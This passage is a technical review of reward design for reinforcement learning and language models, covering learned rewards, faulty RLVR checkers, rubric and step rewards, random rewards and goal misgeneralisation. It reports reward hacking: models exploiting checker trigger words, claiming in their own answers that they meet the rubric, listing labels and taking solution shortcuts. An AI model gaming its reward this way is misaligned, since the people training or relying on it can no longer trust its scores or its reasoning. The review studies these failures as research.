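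A shortcut that fails only occasionally gives a weaker learning signal. Suppose one validation table in 50 distinguishes the silver program from the gold one, and the buffer holds both programs for the other 49. In the worked example, the weights would then move in the right direction at a fiftieth of the speed. But one more table for which the search had found only the gold program would cancel the effect completely.

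That cancellation can happen because the validation reward is as underspecified as the training reward. Agarwal and colleagues argue that MeRL is less susceptible to spurious programs in the validation buffer because it never trains the policy on them directly. The weights can only change which training programs the policy learns from. The argument is reasonable when the spurious programs are unrelated accidents, since no setting of 11 weights will make a policy reproduce many different flukes. It is much weaker when the same shortcut works on both sets, such as reading "silver" as "gold" in tables ranked by gold medals.

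The features impose another limit, because the reward gives the same score to any two successes with the same features. One question asks how many languages have "at least 20,000 speakers". The correct program counts values greater than or equal to 20,000, and a spurious one counts values strictly greater. None of the 11 features describes which comparison a program uses, so the learned reward can't separate these two. (The MeRL policy did choose the correct one, but it must have learned this in some other way, or by luck.)

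In the mazes, the features nearly reveal the solution. The 272 features compare how often a word occurs in the instruction with how often an action occurs in the path, checking whether the counts are equal, and do the same for pairs of words and pairs of actions. Two of the learned numbers control the weights on pairs, one for pairs that match in the same order and one for pairs that match in reverse order. The experimenters had reversed the instructions, so the agent mainly had to learn which words go with which actions and that the order is reversed. Even with this help, MeRL closed only a fifth of the test gap.

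Agarwal and colleagues suggest replacing the linear reward with a neural network to reduce dependence on hand-written features. But a more flexible reward can fit a small validation set more closely, which the maze results show is a risk. Training may also become unstable. *DreamPRM* (2025) used a separate dataset to learn how much to weight each source of training data for a model that scores reasoning steps. Its successor, *DreamPRM-1.5* (2025), learned a weight for each training example instead, and found that a straightforward version of the two-level update often diverged or oscillated.

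### Validating on more varied environments

If the validation contexts differ from the training contexts, the outer loop can penalise behaviour that works only in training. *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (2024) applied this idea to human preferences. It learned a reward model across several training tasks so that the model could guide a policy on a new distribution.

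*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a version on simulated robots. The agent trained in one environment with standard physics. The validation set had 25 environments in which two physical properties, such as mass and friction, ranged from 0.1 to 3 times their normal values. The method, GERS, added a weighted sum of the robot's state and action variables to the training reward. An evolutionary search adjusted the weights to raise the original reward in the validation environments. The table gives average returns in 100 new environments drawn from the same range.

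| Task | One environment, original reward | 26 environments, original reward | One environment, learned reward (GERS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

GERS improved on ordinary training in all four tasks. Training on the validation environments as well (middle column) did better than GERS in two tasks and worse in two. GERS is therefore most useful when a developer can't train in those environments but can get a score from them. Usaratniwart and colleagues give the example of an agent that tests a client's private network for weaknesses.

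The learned reward may not account for all of the improvement. In each round, GERS trained 60 policies with different rewards and continued from the one with the best validation score. This selection could improve generalisation even if the reward never changed, and Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the two effects. The search also used up to about 490 million training steps, compared with 30 million for the ordinary agent. Performance fell sharply when both physical properties went well beyond the validation range. All four tasks give frequent rewards, so the experiment provides little evidence about sparse ones.

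### Learned rewards for language models

The closest successor to MeRL among language models is DERL, which Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) present in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*. A small language model, the proposer, writes a reward as an arithmetic formula over a few hand-written scores. For an agent that does household tasks, the scores are whether it succeeded and how well it did in the early, middle and late parts of the attempt, according to a rule-based check. DERL trains a separate policy with each proposed formula and rewards the proposer with that policy's success rate on a random fifth of the training tasks. Unlike MeRL's reward, the formula can give credit to failed attempts, so DERL also addresses sparsity.

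The table shows success rates in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and ScienceWorld, a simulation of elementary-school science tasks. The columns on new types of task give results for types the agents did not train on.

| Reward | ALFWorld, familiar types (%) | ALFWorld, new types (%) | ScienceWorld, familiar types (%) | ScienceWorld, new types (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 71.1 | 29.7 | 13.7 | 10.9 |
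| Equal average of the scores | 85.4 | 30.5 | 31.3 | 18.0 |
| RLVMR, a hand-designed step reward | 87.9 | 56.3 | 34.4 | 26.5 |
| DERL (basic version) | 89.1 | 65.0 | 43.0 | 30.1 |

DERL improved performance on new types of task even though it selected its reward using validation tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. A likely explanation is that the agents had failed mostly because they lacked skill, and that better intermediate rewards taught them skills that carry over to new tasks. Teaching skills would not help an agent that is already competent but has learned the wrong goal.

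In mathematics, where rewarding the final answer already works well, the basic version raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark only from 59.1% to 60.5%. Averaging the hand-written scores with equal weights lowered accuracy to 54.9%, partly because those scores reward formatting.

DERL still depends on people to write the scores. It can correct a bad score. When Cheng and colleagues reversed the sign of a formatting score, the proposer learned to give it a negative weight. But it can't create a score for a property that nobody thought to measure. The validation check also tests only whether the answer matches or the task is complete, so a faulty method that gets the right result on both splits still gets full credit. DERL also takes a lot of compute, since each proposed formula requires its own training run. In ALFWorld, the basic version proposed eight formulas per round for up to 16 rounds,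 or up to 128 runs.

Some related methods don't use held-out data in the outer loop. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to criticise another's first attempt at a problem, and rewards the critic if the revised answer is correct. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose to 46.6%, compared with 39.6% with an untrained critic and 36.6% with ordinary reinforcement learning. The critic and the solver maximise the same final-answer reward on the same problems. This makes successes more frequent, but the reward doesn't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky route to the answer.

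Held-out data can also become less useful for evaluation when they guide the search for a reward. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write 50 candidate rewards for school-level mathematics problems. They ranked the candidates by their results on the benchmark's test set and gave the model the ranking before it wrote the next batch. The best combination raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.609 to 0.795 on the same test set. A gain this large is unlikely to be luck alone, but the scores probably overstate performance on new problems because the test set had guided the search. Retraining with the best combination three times gave similar scores, which shows that the training is repeatable but doesn't remove this bias. An unbiased estimate would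 need problems that played no part in choosing the reward.

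## Rewarding answers and reasoning steps in language models

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, it writes out a derivation and then an answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) checks only the answer, so a flawed derivation that reaches the correct answer earns the full reward, just as a spurious program does. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly simplifies 16/64 to 1/4, but does so by crossing out the two 6s. Crossing out the 2s in 12/24 would also give 1/4, although the correct answer is 1/2.

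Spurious programs are easier to detect than spurious written reasoning, because researchers can test a program by running it on an altered table. They have to grade written reasoning directly, usually with a second language model, so much of the evidence on this subject depends on the grader's accuracy.

### How often the reasoning is wrong

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to generate 1,000 solutions to problems from a widely used RLVR training set. They split each solution into steps and had a language model judge every step. The table gives their counts for 997 of the solutions.

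| Final answer | Reasoning | Solutions | Steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Every step right | 194 | 1,012 | 0 |
| Right | At least one step wrong | 194 | 916 | 350 |
| Wrong | Every step right | 18 | 101 | 0 |
| Wrong | At least one step wrong | 591 | 3,151 | 1,630 |

Half of the solutions with a right answer contained at least one wrong step, and 18.2% of the steps in those solutions were wrong. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it would reinforce the wrong steps along with the right ones. It would also penalise the right steps in solutions with a wrong answer, and this mistake is more common, since 49.9% of the steps in those solutions were right.

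Some of the wrong steps were probably harmless. If a model computes −5 when it should get 5, and the question asks only for the absolute value, the slip doesn't affect the answer and no one would call the method a shortcut. The audit measures how often the reward doesn't match the quality of the reasoning, but not how often a model has found a bad method it could reuse.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty RLVR checks, includes a study that found a shortcut of that kind. The task was to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The check tested only whether the answer reproduced the labels, so a model could pass by listing them one at a time. One RLVR-trained model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. From about step 250 of training, the reward kept rising while a stricter measure of success fell behind. The gap stayed near zero when the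 check also required the answer to hold on structurally identical versions of the task, where a list of the original examples no longer fits. This is the same method as the altered-table test, and it works here because the answer is a rule that a program can apply to new cases.

### The argument that answer rewards favour sound reasoning

A reward based only on the final answer could still improve derivations on average, if sound ones reach the right answer more often. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They were replying to Yue and colleagues, who had found that a base model, given enough attempts per problem, overtakes the version trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR only makes a model quicker at finding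 solutions it could already find. Wen and colleagues suspect that many of the base model's extra successes are lucky guesses.

Let $p$ be the share of responses with a sound derivation. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a sound derivation ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that a flawed one does. The average reward is $p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the expected GRPO advantages are

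$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{flawed: } -\frac{p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

Sound derivations gain and flawed ones lose whenever $\alpha > \beta$. The proof also assumes that each group of responses contains both successes and failures and is large enough to give stable averages.

With $p = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the advantages are +0.97 and −0.24. But the proof treats all flawed derivations as one class. Suppose some of them are answers that the model remembers and then dresses up with a derivation:

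| Kind of response | Share of responses | Chance of a right answer | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation | 20% | 90% | +0.97 |
| Remembered answer with an invented derivation | 10% | 95% | +1.07 |
| Other flawed derivation | 70% | 21% | −0.43 |

Flawed derivations as a class still succeed 30% of the time and have a negative average advantage, so the theorem holds. But training reinforces the average remembered answer slightly more than the average sound derivation. Wen and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions, writing that biases from pretraining may happen to give right answers and that RLVR could then strengthen them.

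To test their claim, they needed a measure that ignores lucky answers. CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning) is a stricter form of Pass@K, in which at least one of the $K$ responses must have both the right answer and a sound derivation. If $D$ of $G$ sampled responses meet both conditions, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}.$$

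Suppose a model gives 64 responses to a problem. Eight have the right answer, and two of those eight also have a sound derivation. The model's Pass@16 is then 91%, but its CoT-Pass@16 is 44%.

Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on mathematics using RLVR. On problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American competition, the base model caught up on Pass@K as $K$ grew, but the RLVR model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every $K$ up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on two easier benchmarks, and RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

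Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model grade each derivation several times, reported results under lenient, majority and strict voting rules, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. They tested only one main pair of models, but for that pair, the results are good evidence that answer rewards taught the model more than how to guess faster. The results also suggest that some of the falls in pass@256 reported earlier may reflect fewer lucky guesses rather than fewer problems solved by valid reasoning.

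Their own training run shows a limit of the argument. Among responses with right answers, the share with sound derivations rose from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial fraction of the derivations still had flaws. By then the theorem's condition on groups no longer held for many of those questions. Once every response in a group has the right answer, GRPO no longer favours the sound derivations over the lucky ones.

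### Leaps to the answer

Mang and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on answer rewards and had annotators classify the right answers that still rested on faulty reasoning. Most of the six types of error they found are familiar from students' work, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero or testing a few cases and declaring a general rule. In the strangest type, which they call "miracle steps", the right expression appears with no derivation after confused or failed work. In one solution, the model tries two pairs of functions that don't satisfy an equation, then writes the correct pair and checks it only for $n = 1$.

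To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. Depending on the benchmark, these included the right answer for 33% to 73% of the problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 blind guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other kinds of faulty reasoning.

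They consider memorised answers a likely cause but describe the link as a correlation. Some problems may also be easier than they look, or the model may narrow down the answer by rough estimation. Rewarding answers would reinforce the leap in any of these cases.

On AIME 2024, this model found the right answer within 1,024 attempts for about 58% of problems, but only 26.7% when a grader also required sound reasoning. So it never produced a sound solution for more than half of the problems it answered correctly. Wen and colleagues showed that a trained model reasons better than its untrained version, which is consistent with this result because answer rewards can improve reasoning and still leave much of it unsound.

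### Answers found by searching

Larger models also get credit for answers they haven't derived. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied what they call solution hacking, in which a model guesses, searches or enumerates instead of carrying out the step that a problem was meant to test. It occurred in 2.2% of solutions to ordinary problems, 28.3% of those to olympiad problems and 37.4% of those to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark of expert questions. Depending on the frontier model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers marked correct involved solution hacking.

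Some of these are arguably not failures. In one example, the problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model takes the sixth root, tests nearby numbers for primality and multiplies candidates until the product matches. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it replaces the number theory the problem was about. However, a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves the answer is right. A teacher might still object to the method, but it would be acceptable to someone who only needed the factors.

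The measurements are also rough. The automatic judge agreed with expert labels about 75% of the time. It caught 61% of expert-confirmed hacks, and its overall rate implies that experts considered about a third of the solutions it flagged to be clean. The two kinds of mistake partly cancel out, so the totals are more reliable than the verdict on any one solution.

Ren and colleagues also told models not to use shortcuts and to abstain if they had no valid derivation. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the strictest instruction lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%. The share of answers that were both right and properly derived fell much less, from 41.2% to 35.2%, so much of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts. These experiments tested models that had already been trained, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning taught the models to take shortcuts or they would have done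 so anyway.

### Why the structure of checker errors matters more than their rate

The checks described so far judged the final answer accurately, but checks are often inaccurate. Gupta and Joshi report that one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. Such checkers usually reject right answers because of their format or notation. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

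Let $\rho^-$ be the chance that a checker rejects a right answer and $\rho^+$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A right answer earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference between them,

$$J = 1 - \rho^- - \rho^+,$$

measures how much of the signal remains. It is 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. If the errors are random, theory predicts that learning slows in proportion to $J$, stops at $J = 0$ and goes backwards when $J$ is negative.

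Training can improve a model even when many of the rewards are randomly wrong. In one study in the review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves $J = 0.2$. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, so $J$ alone does not predict the result for every model.

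Errors that follow a pattern can do far more damage, because a model can learn the pattern. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic tasks with specific errors built into the checker. With a correct checker, the model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker also accepted wrong responses that contained the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it accepted wrong responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that got wrong responses accepted only half the time did not cause similar harm, because using it brought too little extra reward.

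The damage depended on how often the model produced the trigger at the start of training, multiplied by how much extra reward the trigger brought. An exploit is a kind of rare success, so a model that never produces it can't learn it, even if the checker would accept it every time. Once the model had learned an exploit, the exploit was hard to remove. Using a perfect checker every tenth step turned the plateau into a delay. Preventing the collapse required using one every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

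Similar failures happen without any planted error. In one study, a language model served as the checker and tended to accept responses that only sounded like the start of an argument. Eventually, 94% of the trained model's outputs were "Thought Process:". With another such checker, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the checker accepted.

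Weak unit tests for code were much less harmful in the one study that measured their effect closely. The original tests for MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, accepted 15.3% of an untrained model's programs that a more thorough set of tests rejected, although only about half of the programs inspected were actually wrong. Training on the original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but held-out accuracy differed by only 0.20. The share of programs wrongly accepted did not grow over 800 training steps, probably because each weak test suite let through a different mistake, so there was no single trick to learn. Guu and colleagues expected the updates from unrelated spurious programs to cancel out for a similar reason.

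This evidence supports Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that the structure of errors matters more than their rate, but it comes from a narrow range of models and experiments. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. The distinction between random and exploitable errors comes from a single controlled experiment, and several other central results come from one training run or one pairing of model and checker.

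If the goal is sound reasoning, accepting a right answer from a flawed derivation is also a false acceptance, and the harm again depends on whether the model can keep getting rewarded for the same flaw. Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives the right answer, but the method rarely works on other fractions, so training should soon discourage it. Recalling an answer, however, works on every problem the model has memorised, and listing labels works on every task that has the same kind of check. This would explain why listing labels spread so widely.

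### Scoring the steps with a learned model

One remedy is to reward the reasoning as well as the answer. A process reward model is a network trained to score each step of a solution, so it can reward a good start to a failed attempt and penalise a bad step in a successful one.

It is also an imperfect checker that models can exploit. Some methods multiply the step scores, or take the lowest, and use the result as the only reward. In one such run in Gupta and Joshi's review, accuracy on school-level problems dropped from 71% to 31%. Another study found that rephrasing the responses removed 43% of the gain in reward, which suggests that the model had learned wording that earned higher scores. *VeriGate* reports that these scores match correctness fairly well on easier problems but much less well on hard ones, where many right solutions receive low scores.

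*VeriGate* therefore uses step scores only if every response in a group has a wrong answer, when GRPO would have no signal. Each step is credited with its own score plus those of all later steps. If the scores are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the steps get 1.9, 1.0 and 0.8, so a step gets more credit when high-scoring steps follow it. The method compares these totals across all responses to the same problem, so adding the same amount to every total has no effect. This removes one way to exploit the scorer, but a style that raises every step's score by a constant still favours responses with more steps, because their totals contain more terms.

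The method raised average accuracy across six benchmarks by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. It addresses sparsity but not underspecification, because once one response in a group has the right answer, the reward depends only on whether each answer is correct. Flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer then gets as much credit as sound reasoning.

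Formal proofs allow a stricter check on reasoning steps. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on puzzles in which a statement is true, false or undetermined given some premises. The model argues for each possibility separately and writes formal proofs for "true" and "false", which the proof checker Lean then tests. Each line of argument earns its own reward, in addition to the reward for the final answer. Average accuracy improved by between 1.83% and 6.39% over the strongest alternatives, depending on the model, though the full system also repairs failed proofs at test time. Lean checks only the formal statement, so a valid proof can support the wrong conclusion if the translation from ordinary language is wrong. Arguments that a statement is undetermined have no formal proof to check.

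### Rubrics written for each problem

A rubric lists criteria for a good response to a particular problem, such as "shows that the denominator is not zero". Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, write rubrics for about 9,000 mathematics problems. They then trained a small model to grade solutions from 0 to 10 against these rubrics, and used that grade in place of the answer reward.

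Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Unchecked preconditions, such as dividing by a quantity that might be zero, fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this to longer derivations, in which small slips are more likely. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

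Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the grades used to train the small model and judged the final results, so the trained model may partly have learned to produce output that Gemini rates highly. This is less of a concern because Mang and colleagues found that Gemini's verdicts agreed well with those of human experts and showed no bias towards their method. They did not compare rubrics with direct grading by Gemini, so it is uncertain how much the rubrics contribute.

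Rubric rewards can fail badly when the grader gives credit for a response's claims about itself rather than for its content. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer open-ended science questions, with a language model grading each response against a rubric. They first trained one model to imitate finished answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for phrases typical of such claims flagged 75.2% of the model's responses. One response that described itself as "at least 7000 words long" and included the claim that it "meets the rubric criteria" received a perfect score. When the same grader rescored the flagged responses with instructions to give no credit for such claims, the average score over all responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

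A second model was first trained on its own responses, using the next words to which the larger model, again given the rubric, assigned higher probability at each point. After the same amount of reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of its responses, and stricter marking barely changed its score (0.894 to 0.889). Both teachers were given the rubric and both models had the same grader, so neither factor alone can explain the difference. This suggests that a model's starting point affects whether it finds an exploit, as in the experiment with trigger words.

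### Rubrics for each step

A rubric that produces one grade per response still reinforces good and bad steps alike. Xie and colleagues have a language model assign each criterion to the step it concerns. A step earns credit for meeting the ordinary criteria, extra credit for something exceptional, and a penalty for a known mistake. The method compares each step's score with those of the same-numbered step in other responses, then adds the result to the answer's usual advantage only for the tokens in that step.

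The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is an improved version of GRPO that also rewards only answers.

| Training | Qwen3-8B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| Answer reward (GRPO) | 58.5 | 61.7 |
| Answer reward (DAPO) | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| One rubric score per response | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Rubric scores for each step | 72.5 | 75.8 |

The step-wise version gained 3.6 and 2.8 points over a single rubric score. Without comparing steps across responses, the smaller model's accuracy fell sharply to 56.8%. It is a little surprising that this comparison helps so much, because two responses that take different routes may do unrelated things in their third step.

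The evidence that the reasoning also improved is weaker. On 30 AIME problems, the share of responses with a right answer and no wrong step rose from 34.5% to 46.7%, but this is a change from 10 of 29 responses to 14 of 30. Only two of the responses with a right answer from the model with a single rubric score contained a wrong step, so there were few such errors to correct.

Xie and colleagues also blame the single rubric score for endless self-correction, in which a model keeps rewriting its work in a way that looks thorough. They found such loops in 48.1% of responses with one score and 26.5% with step-wise scores. The untrained model already looped in 56.8% of responses, so the problem predates the single score. But the single score changed the form of the loops, raising the average number of self-correcting phrases per response from 0.9 to 25.4.

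### Training on random rewards

The reward may not be responsible for all of the improvement in these comparisons. In an experiment summarised by Gupta and Joshi, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Such rewards correspond to $J = 0$, so they should not help the model learn which answers are right. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The effect was largely specific to Qwen, as Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

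Shao and colleagues suggested that the cause was clipping, which limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. Random rewards should raise and lower the probability of each response equally on average, but clipping could shift the balance towards what the model already tends to do. For this Qwen model, that would include reasoning in the style of computer code, which often helps it with mathematics. Chen, Li and colleagues calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the result. They argue instead that random rewards do less harm to a more accurate model because it produces fewer wrong responses for them to reinforce.

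Others think the model had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when shown the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside the model when the rewards carry no useful information. During training on deliberately incorrect rewards, the model became more confident of the reference answers but worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo got worse on both measures. Yan and colleagues traced the effect to a few middle layers, where they could raise or lower accuracy on the leaked benchmarks by strengthening or weakening particular neurons. Accuracy rose only slightly on a newer benchmark that the model had probably not seen.

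Memorised tests can't be the whole explanation, because random rewards sometimes work on newly generated problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used synthetic arithmetic problems and two saved versions of the same OLMo model. One was saved at the end of its main pretraining and the other shortly afterwards, when it had begun to train on more carefully chosen data. They trained both versions on the same responses with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of responses.

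| Version in training | Accuracy at start (%) | Average gain on the earlier version's responses | Average gain on the later version's responses | Best final accuracy in any run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 points | 2.9 points | 14.0 |
| Later | 13.5 | 4.5 points | 13.7 points | 80.0 |

Both versions learned from identical responses, so the quality of those responses can't explain why the later one gained more. Something about the starting model must also matter. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They attribute this to abilities that the model has but doesn't reliably use, which the prompt brings out and random updates then strengthen.

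The best runs make random rewards look more useful than they are. The 80% run used the earlier version's responses, on which the later version gained only 4.5 points on average. Researchers can identify such a run only by testing it against known answers, so choosing it uses information that the rewards did not contain.

Each explanation may be right about different cases. Memorised answers fit Qwen's results on older benchmarks, and unused abilities fit OLMo's results on new problems. In both cases, a large part of the improvement comes from pretraining, as it does when the rewards are correct. For example, two OLMo versions that both started at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend testing any new reward on several model families, using problems published after the models' training cutoffs, and comparing it with a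 random reward.

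## Goal misgeneralisation when training fits more than one goal

A model can learn the wrong behaviour from a correct reward as well as from a faulty checker. In CoinRun, if every training level has its coin at the right-hand end, the agent can learn to go right instead of learning to get the coin. Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues studied this failure at about the same time, and the former adopted the name "goal misgeneralisation" from the latter. Their definitions differ in how they separate competent pursuit of a wrong goal from incompetence.

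### Two definitions

For Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent earns little reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward from the one used in training. To make "acts capably" precise, they compare two explanations of its behaviour. Either its actions serve some goal, or it is a "device" that turns observations into actions by a fixed rule. The probabilities of a trajectory $\tau$ under these explanations are

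$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The sums run over possible reward functions $R$ and possible devices $d$, and each $\eta$ is a prior, the weight a candidate has before the behaviour is observed. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over the trajectories it produces there. If the device explanation fits better, the low reward is a capability failure.

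They checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using trajectories they generated by rule to imitate four kinds of policy. Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation.

| Behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability that it is pursuing a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal's old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
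| Moves at random unless it comes across a memorised path | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The policy that goes to the old position is as clearly goal-directed as the successful ones, and only its low reward shows that something is wrong. The calculation was feasible because one can list every possible goal on a small grid. Langosco and colleagues concede that it soon becomes intractable in larger environments, where choosing a useful prior over goals is also hard. They did not apply it to their trained game-playing agents, which they judged by their behaviour.

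Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation for any learning system, whether or not it learns from rewards. A model is capable of a task in a given setting if quick tuning, such as a better prompt or a little further training, would make it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or desire anything.

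The simplest example is an assistant that learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three and dislikes stops most. In both training examples she took the only non-stop flight, which flew at night and was not the cheapest. The weights 1, −5 and 2 predict the same choices, but an assistant with those weights favours expensive night flights, and on a new list it picks the one Alice would like least. It is still capable of the intended task, because changing its weights would fix it. It isn't capable of choosing the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because that would need a feature it doesn't have.

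The two definitions can give different results for an agent that runs past a coin because it recognises coins only at the end of a level. The agent competently goes to the wrong place, so Langosco and colleagues would call this goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues would do so only if quick tuning could teach the agent to collect the coin; otherwise, they would call it a capability failure. Their condition fits the idea of a model that could do the right thing but doesn't. However, "quick" has no agreed threshold, and they describe their account of capability as provisional.

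The right remedy depends on whether an agent fails through incompetence or by pursuing the wrong goal. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider an agent that plans using a learned model of its environment and a learned estimate of reward. Improving the environment model should reduce the agent's blunders. But if the reward estimate is systematically wrong, a better environment model can make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

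### Four experiments with game-playing agents

Langosco and colleagues modified games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates levels automatically. They typically trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The agents did not see the test conditions during training, except in the experiments that varied the training levels.

| Task | What earns reward | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did at test |
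|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching the coin | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in any accessible place | Ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reaching a yellow diagonal line | Line in a random place | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Usually went to the gem |
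| Keys and chests | Opening a chest, which uses up a key | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

Randomising the coin's position in just 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. The original training levels already varied in their obstacles and enemies, but this variation had not prevented the failure.

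Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. Their original agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, which suggests that it reached coins only by accident. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was placed. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so it may not have ignored coins entirely.

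The agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than to go right, since the coin in training was also next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there. But the critic, which predicts future reward during training, gave its highest predictions just before the wall, and its predictions at the end of a level were high whether or not a coin was visible. The policy had therefore learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin. A developer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's predictions would have been wrong.

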